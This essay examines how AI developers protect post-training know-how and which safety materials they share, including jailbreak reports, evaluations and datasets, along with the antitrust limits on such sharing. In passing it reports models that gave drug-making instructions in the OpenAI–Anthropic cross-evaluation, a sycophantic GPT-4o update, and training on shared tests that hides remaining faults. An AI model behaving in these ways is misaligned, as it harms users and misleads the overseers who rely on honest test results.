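OpenAI described InstructGPT's training in detail in March 2022. A year later, its GPT-4 technical report said that OpenAI had used human-feedback training but, citing competition and safety, gave no details of the training method, dataset construction, model size or computing power. OpenAI evidently thought rivals could use this information, which suggests that at least some of its advantage was in knowledge that people could write down. But the report left out details of the base model as well as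 post-training, so the omission doesn't show which OpenAI most wanted to protect.

Developers also usually don't disclose which data companies they use, and workers often have to sign confidentiality agreements, Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*. Managers of one worker, Katya, referred to the developer only as "the client". This secrecy could protect a training recipe, but it could also protect a company's reputation, since Dias describes low pay and precarious conditions that customers might dislike.

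A 2026 security breach at Mercor shows how much developers may worry about what a vendor knows. On 30 March, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the data allegedly included source code, experts' personal information and video interviews with them. Within days, Meta paused its work with Mercor, reportedly because the breach might have exposed secrets about how laboratories develop their models. Meta had still not resumed that work in July.

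Kannegieter stresses that outsiders don't know what the hackers obtained, including how much training data or information about laboratories' methods. Meta's pause is evidence of what it feared, but it doesn't show that any such secret leaked. Pausing was also easier for Meta than it might have been for others, because Meta owned nearly half of Scale AI. After the breach, Mercor was still telling potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among its top customers.

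The stolen data was allegedly for sale at $1 million for nonexclusive use, while Mercor paid its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Kannegieter takes this as a sign of how cheaply a rival could acquire an expensive investment. The data would be a bargain if it included a large share of Mercor's finished work, but the price isn't evidence that it did, because the hackers could sell copies to many buyers and buyers could not be sure what they would get.

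What a rival could learn would also depend on what the files contained. Finished tasks and answers would be data that the rival could have bought but got without paying. Instructions to experts, scoring rules and notes on failed projects would be written know-how, which could help the rival make new data of its own. Neither kind of file would include everything that the people who ran the projects had learned.

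### Lawsuits and hiring

Scale AI sued Mercor in 2025 for misappropriating trade secrets. According to TechCrunch, Scale alleged that an employee who later joined Mercor "stole more than 100 confidential documents" about Scale's customer strategies and other proprietary matters. Knowledge of customer strategies would mainly help another vendor win contracts. The description of the documents gives little reason to think Mercor could have learned from them how to train a model or get better judgments from labelers.

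Companies can get much of the same knowledge legally by hiring people. Meta hired Wang and some of his colleagues as part of its deal with Scale. Mercor has recruited several leading researchers from OpenAI and other companies for a new research department, according to 硅星人Pro. If these researchers have the kind of tacit knowledge that Schulman described, it could now benefit any developer that buys from Mercor, including OpenAI's competitors.

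The pay offered to top researchers suggests that developers consider some people very hard to replace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta, a competitor, had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He didn't say that the offers were for skill at post-training, and they could equally reflect general research ability, experience with base models, or the benefit of weakening a rival.

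How developers use their own researchers is more specific evidence. People familiar with DeepSeek told 硅星人Pro that about 90% of its researchers work on data and only a small number on algorithms. At Chinese developers more generally, teams may label data while they wait for computing hardware. These accounts are unconfirmed, but they fit McGrath's view that the important innovation is in the data. They also suggest that developers who buy data from vendors still have some of their most expensive employees decide what data they need and make some of it.

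## Which parts of safety work rivals can share

Developers pay heavily for training data and guard their training methods, but some also share safety information with one another. A rival's unsafe model can hurt the public and damage trust in the whole industry, so they have a reason to share. But help with safety may also help the rival sell a better product. OpenAI, for example, used RLHF both to make its models refuse harmful requests and to make them useful to customers.

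Safety work is ideal to share if it makes a rival's models much safer, adds little to their capabilities, and doesn't take rare skill to use. Few items meet all three conditions. Nobody has measured the gains directly, so the ratings in the table are judgments based on actual cases. Some involve the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined a year later.

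| Item | Actual case | Gain in safety | Gain in capability | Skill the rival needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | The 2017 paper on human feedback | A way to train for goals that are hard to write down | Large for a skilled reader | High |
| Test results | OpenAI–Anthropic cross-evaluation, jailbreak reports | Warning of particular faults | Small | Low to understand, higher to fix |
| Evaluation tools | The forum's evaluation datasets | A way to check for faults after every change | Small, unless the rival trains on the test | Moderate |
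| Behavior specifications | OpenAI's Model Spec | Rules for hard cases | Small | High |
| Labeling instructions | InstructGPT's instructions | More consistent judgments of harm | Moderate | Moderate |
| Preference datasets | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Ready-made judgments of harm | Moderate to large | Moderate |
| Reward models | Public reward models | Automatic scoring of harmful answers | Large if the model also scores helpfulness | Moderate |
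| Training code | OpenAI's 2019 code | Small on its own | Large | Moderate |
| Staff exchanges | Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic | Large | Large | Low if the visitors stay |

### Test results and failure reports

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side. Anthropic tested the models for sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help people misuse them, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. The tests ran with some external safeguards switched off, so the results reflect the models themselves more than the finished products.

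None of the models tested seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to their models and reported what went wrong, but they did not share preference data, reward models or training code. OpenAI could therefore learn that GPT-4.1 was too willing to help a user who wanted to make drugs, without learning how Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse. Both companies published their findings on 27 August, so other developers could look for the same faults in their own models.

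It is harder to say whether the exercise made any model safer. OpenAI (2025) noted that GPT-5, launched in the meantime, had improved substantially in areas such as sycophancy. But OpenAI had been working on sycophancy since it withdrew the GPT-4o update in April, and it would probably have made some of these improvements anyway.

The Frontier Model Forum has a more regular arrangement. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement on sharing three kinds of information, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members can report vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model, and "capabilities of concern", such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The forum had already arranged for researchers at other companies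 to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's threat reports.

By February 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum published its *Progress Update*, members had used the agreement to share collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum says this helped them make their models safer, but the update gives no figures and no example of one company fixing a fault because another had reported it. The agreement's categories do not include ordinary preference data, reward models or training code, and the forum says its system protects members' intellectual property.

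A jailbreak report is useful even to a company with little training skill. The company can try the prompt on its own model within minutes. If the prompt works, the company can block similar requests or delay a release while it looks for a better fix. Microsoft's five-turn limit on Sydney was a crude response of this kind. Training the model to resist a whole family of jailbreaks without refusing innocent requests takes more skill.

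Reports about dangerous capabilities reveal somewhat more. If one developer tells another that its model can now run a long cyberattack without help, the other learns that such a model is possible. It still has to build one, but ChatGPT's release showed that rivals may redirect their effort just because they know something can work.

### Cooperation against copying

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information about distillation through the forum. People familiar with the arrangement said the companies wanted to detect attempts to extract results from their models in breach of their terms of service. This is cooperation on security, but it also protects the companies' revenue from competitors.

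The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from February 2026, gives the safety argument for it, which is that a copied model may keep its teacher's ability to write dangerous code while learning little or none of its safety training. Earlier evidence only partly supports this worry, since Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers also learned to refuse unsuitable requests. The difference probably depends on what the copier collects. Someone who collects only solutions to coding problems gives the new model no examples of refusal.

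The companies can share evidence of copying without revealing how they train their models. The commercial benefit to the three companies is much more certain than any gain in safety, which depends on who is copying and what they do with the result.

### Papers, specifications and instructions

A developer can't control who benefits from a published paper, but it could limit the audience by sending the research privately to other leading developers. In an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one participant suggests that company lawyers and communications staff might approve this more readily than publication because it carries less risk of bad publicity. However, the recipients would be the developer's most skilled competitors, so a private channel suits a list of jailbreaks better than a new training method.

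OpenAI's Model Spec gives competitors less help in improving their models' abilities. First published in May 2024, it is a long set of rules for how OpenAI's models should behave, such as whose instructions to follow when a business customer and a user want different things. OpenAI planned for its researchers and labelers to use the rules as guidelines for human-feedback training, and in February 2025 it released the text for anyone to copy. A rival that starts from these rules can skip some long internal arguments. It may also pick up ideas about tone and product design, but it doesn't get the data OpenAI used to teach its models the rules.

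Getting a model to follow such rules is the hard part. The February 2025 version already included a rule against sycophancy, but two months later OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that plainly broke the company's own rule. A less experienced company therefore can't expect the text alone to improve its models much. It could more easily use the rules to write tests.

Labeling instructions are closer to the daily work of training. They can make labelers more consistent, but OpenAI's labelers in 2020 also needed practice and correction, which they couldn't get from a document. Sharing instructions gives rivals more commercially valuable knowledge, because the instructions usually cover what makes an answer useful as well as what makes it harmful.

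Developers can, to some extent, share safety work without sharing the know-how that makes their models useful. Forum members have worked together on dual-use prompts, which are requests that a legitimate researcher or an attacker might make, such as a question about how a virus spreads. They used the information-sharing agreement to develop evaluation datasets and documents on how models should respond. A company could use these materials to decide where its model should stop helping without learning how to make the model better at ordinary work.

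### Data, reward models, code and people

Anthropic released the HH-RLHF dataset in 2022 with the paper on its assistant. The dataset contains human comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness (the "HH" in the name). A rival could train a reward model on these comparisons without recruiting labelers. Anthropic did not release its own reward models or the finished assistant.

Anthropic also warned people to use the dataset to train reward models, not to train chatbots to imitate the conversations, because such chatbots would probably be harmful. Many of the harmlessness comparisons start with someone trying to get the model to misbehave, and the preferred answer may only be the less bad of the two. A user who knew the general idea of fine-tuning, but not this detail, could make a model more dangerous by training it on safety data.

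Releasing only the harmlessness comparisons would have helped rivals less with their products, but it might not have given them a good safety system. Anthropic later reported that its labelers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, which taught its assistant to be evasive. A company that trained on the same comparisons could develop the same fault. Developers also need judgments about helpfulness to keep a model from refusing too much, so safety data is hard to separate completely from data that improves the product.

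HH-RLHF gave only a modest improvement in later benchmark tests, so Anthropic probably gave away little by the standards of 2026 when it released the dataset. Releasing a new dataset of the same kind would give away more. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that finding or creating datasets that improve a model's capabilities is a major part of cutting-edge AI work. Developers could give away less by waiting a year or two before releasing data, though by then the examples might not cover the newest kinds of misuse.

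A reward model is even more convenient for a rival, because it can score new answers based on the judgments of many labelers. Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in Llama 2, which suggests that a developer could share only the safety one. The recipient would still need to notice when its language model had learned to give answers that score well for bad reasons. Someone could also misuse a safety reward model by reversing its scores and training a harmful model, which OpenAI did by accident in 2019.

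Training code has little to do with safety in particular. The same PPO code can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write better advertisements, depending on the rewards. Huang and colleagues found released code very useful for settling details that OpenAI's paper had left open, so sharing code would mainly help a rival train models more reliably.

Staff exchanges would probably transfer the most knowledge, as the TEA laser and Anthropic's early progress suggest. A visiting researcher can show a rival why a safety method failed and help fix it. But the same person knows which data mixtures worked and which expensive experiments to avoid, and can't easily withhold it.

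Outside evaluators offer some of the benefit with less risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to developers' systems, training processes and safety practices. Evaluators who worked inside several companies could still carry know-how between them, as vendors' staff can. But they would have no product of their own to improve, and they could report a fault without explaining how another company had fixed it.

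### Sharing ideas and withholding know-how

A developer could contribute to safety research and keep some of its lead by publishing its safety ideas but not the know-how needed to use them. Readers could check and criticize the ideas, while competitors would still have to build the system. Meta needed a large team and more than a million comparisons to produce Llama 2-Chat, even after OpenAI had published the main steps.

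Publishing ideas while withholding know-how gives a developer the least protection against skilled rivals, which are probably its main concern. Prior experience helps companies absorb new knowledge, so skilled rivals gain the most from a published idea. Withholding know-how also makes no difference if a rival already has it.

Missing know-how could also make safety methods less effective. A company that does a poor job of training a chatbot to give useful answers will soon hear about it from customers. If it does a poor job of training the chatbot to refuse rare but dangerous requests, almost nobody will notice until someone makes one. The company may also take more risks because it believes the method has worked. Missing know-how can therefore damage safety more than sales, which is a reason to share more practical detail about safety methods than about other training.

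To judge what is commercially sensitive, developers would also do better to ask whether an item has much use outside safety than whether it is an idea or know-how. RLHF was an idea, and it helped every developer that could use it build better products. A collection of jailbreaks is detailed practical knowledge, but a rival can do little with it except find and fix weaknesses, or attack other companies' models.

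By that standard, tests and failure reports are good candidates for sharing. For example, OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gave other developers a reason to test for sycophancy without giving them OpenAI's reward signals.

However, a test loses much of its value if developers train on it. Suppose a model complies with 60 of a test's 200 harmful requests, or 30%. The developer trains it to refuse those 200 requests, and it then complies with 2, or 1%. On 200 new requests of the same kind, it complies with 50, or 25%. Judged by the shared test, the problem has almost disappeared, but most of it remains. A company can cause this without intending to cheat, because repeatedly changing the training until the score improves also fits the model to the test.

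Tests of dangerous knowledge have a different problem, because they could teach a model some of the knowledge they are meant to detect. One example is the Virology Capability Test, a set of difficult virology questions with correct answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025), the test is part of the research supported by more than $10 million allocated through the forum's partnership with the AI Safety Fund.

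Automatic graders can reveal still more. The forum's distillation brief warns that someone can ask a strong model to explain how it grades answers, then use its criteria and reasoning to train another model. If a shared test fully explained every score, a rival could use the explanations to improve its own model's general reasoning. Returning only the score would reveal less but make any fault the test found harder to fix.

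The 2025 cross-evaluation avoided some of these problems because each company ran its own tests and could keep part of them private. But each company had to let a competitor collect its model's answers, which could be used for distillation. A few thousand answers about sabotage and flattery would probably be poor training data for a commercial product, but the same number of worked solutions to hard math problems could be valuable, since LIMO performed well after training on only 817 examples. Developers that repeat the exercise could reduce this risk by limiting how many answers the other side collects and keeping to topics with little commercial value.

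### What competition law allows

In the United States, competitors also have to consider antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing and information sharing could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage companies from doing either. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without a detailed inquiry. They usually judge joint research under the "rule of reason", which weighs its harms and benefits to competition. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act confirms this treatment. If companies notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement, the Act also reduces the damages they may owe. Holland & Knight considers the Act only partial protection for an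 agreement to slow AI development.

A safety motive doesn't make an agreement lawful. An unnamed expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers had banned competitive bidding because, they argued, it would lead to unsafe work, and the Court rejected that defense. The case is a greater obstacle to an agreement on when to release models than to a warning about a jailbreak, because the warning leaves each company free to compete.

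In 2014, federal agencies considered properly designed sharing of technical cybersecurity threat information unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. That information excluded prices, costs, customers, output and strategic plans. By analogy, rivals can fairly safely exchange reports of model vulnerabilities, but discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of development carries much more risk. Shared tests can also create antitrust risk if they become a condition for releasing a model. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published by aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when its competitor's model reaches the market.

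In 2026 there was still no general federal guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). They were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts in *The Prompt* (2026) what the new version should cover. In November most of the experts opposed a special exemption for AI companies, but many wanted guidance or a quick way to get the agencies' opinion on a particular plan.

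The companies disagree about how much antitrust protection they need. Amodei wanted a narrow exemption, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't require one, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the effort to add such an exemption to defense legislation.

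Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a proposed collaboration. The department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, said in September 2026 that any leading AI company could have a meeting but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Private parties could still sue over a collaboration the department had approved. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among AI developers to slow progress.

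Developers also compete as buyers, so sharing what they pay labelers and vendors raises a separate problem. If several large developers told one another what they paid labelers, each could avoid offering more than the others, and wages might stay low without an explicit agreement. Vendors' prices could stay low in the same way. Exchanging the figures through a shared service wouldn't necessarily help. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that in recent cases about pricing software, two appeals courts focused on whether the software pooled competitors' private information.

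Developers can share what they have learned about labeling without disclosing these figures. For example, a competitor can use a warning that paying labelers for speed can encourage shortcuts, even without knowing the wage.
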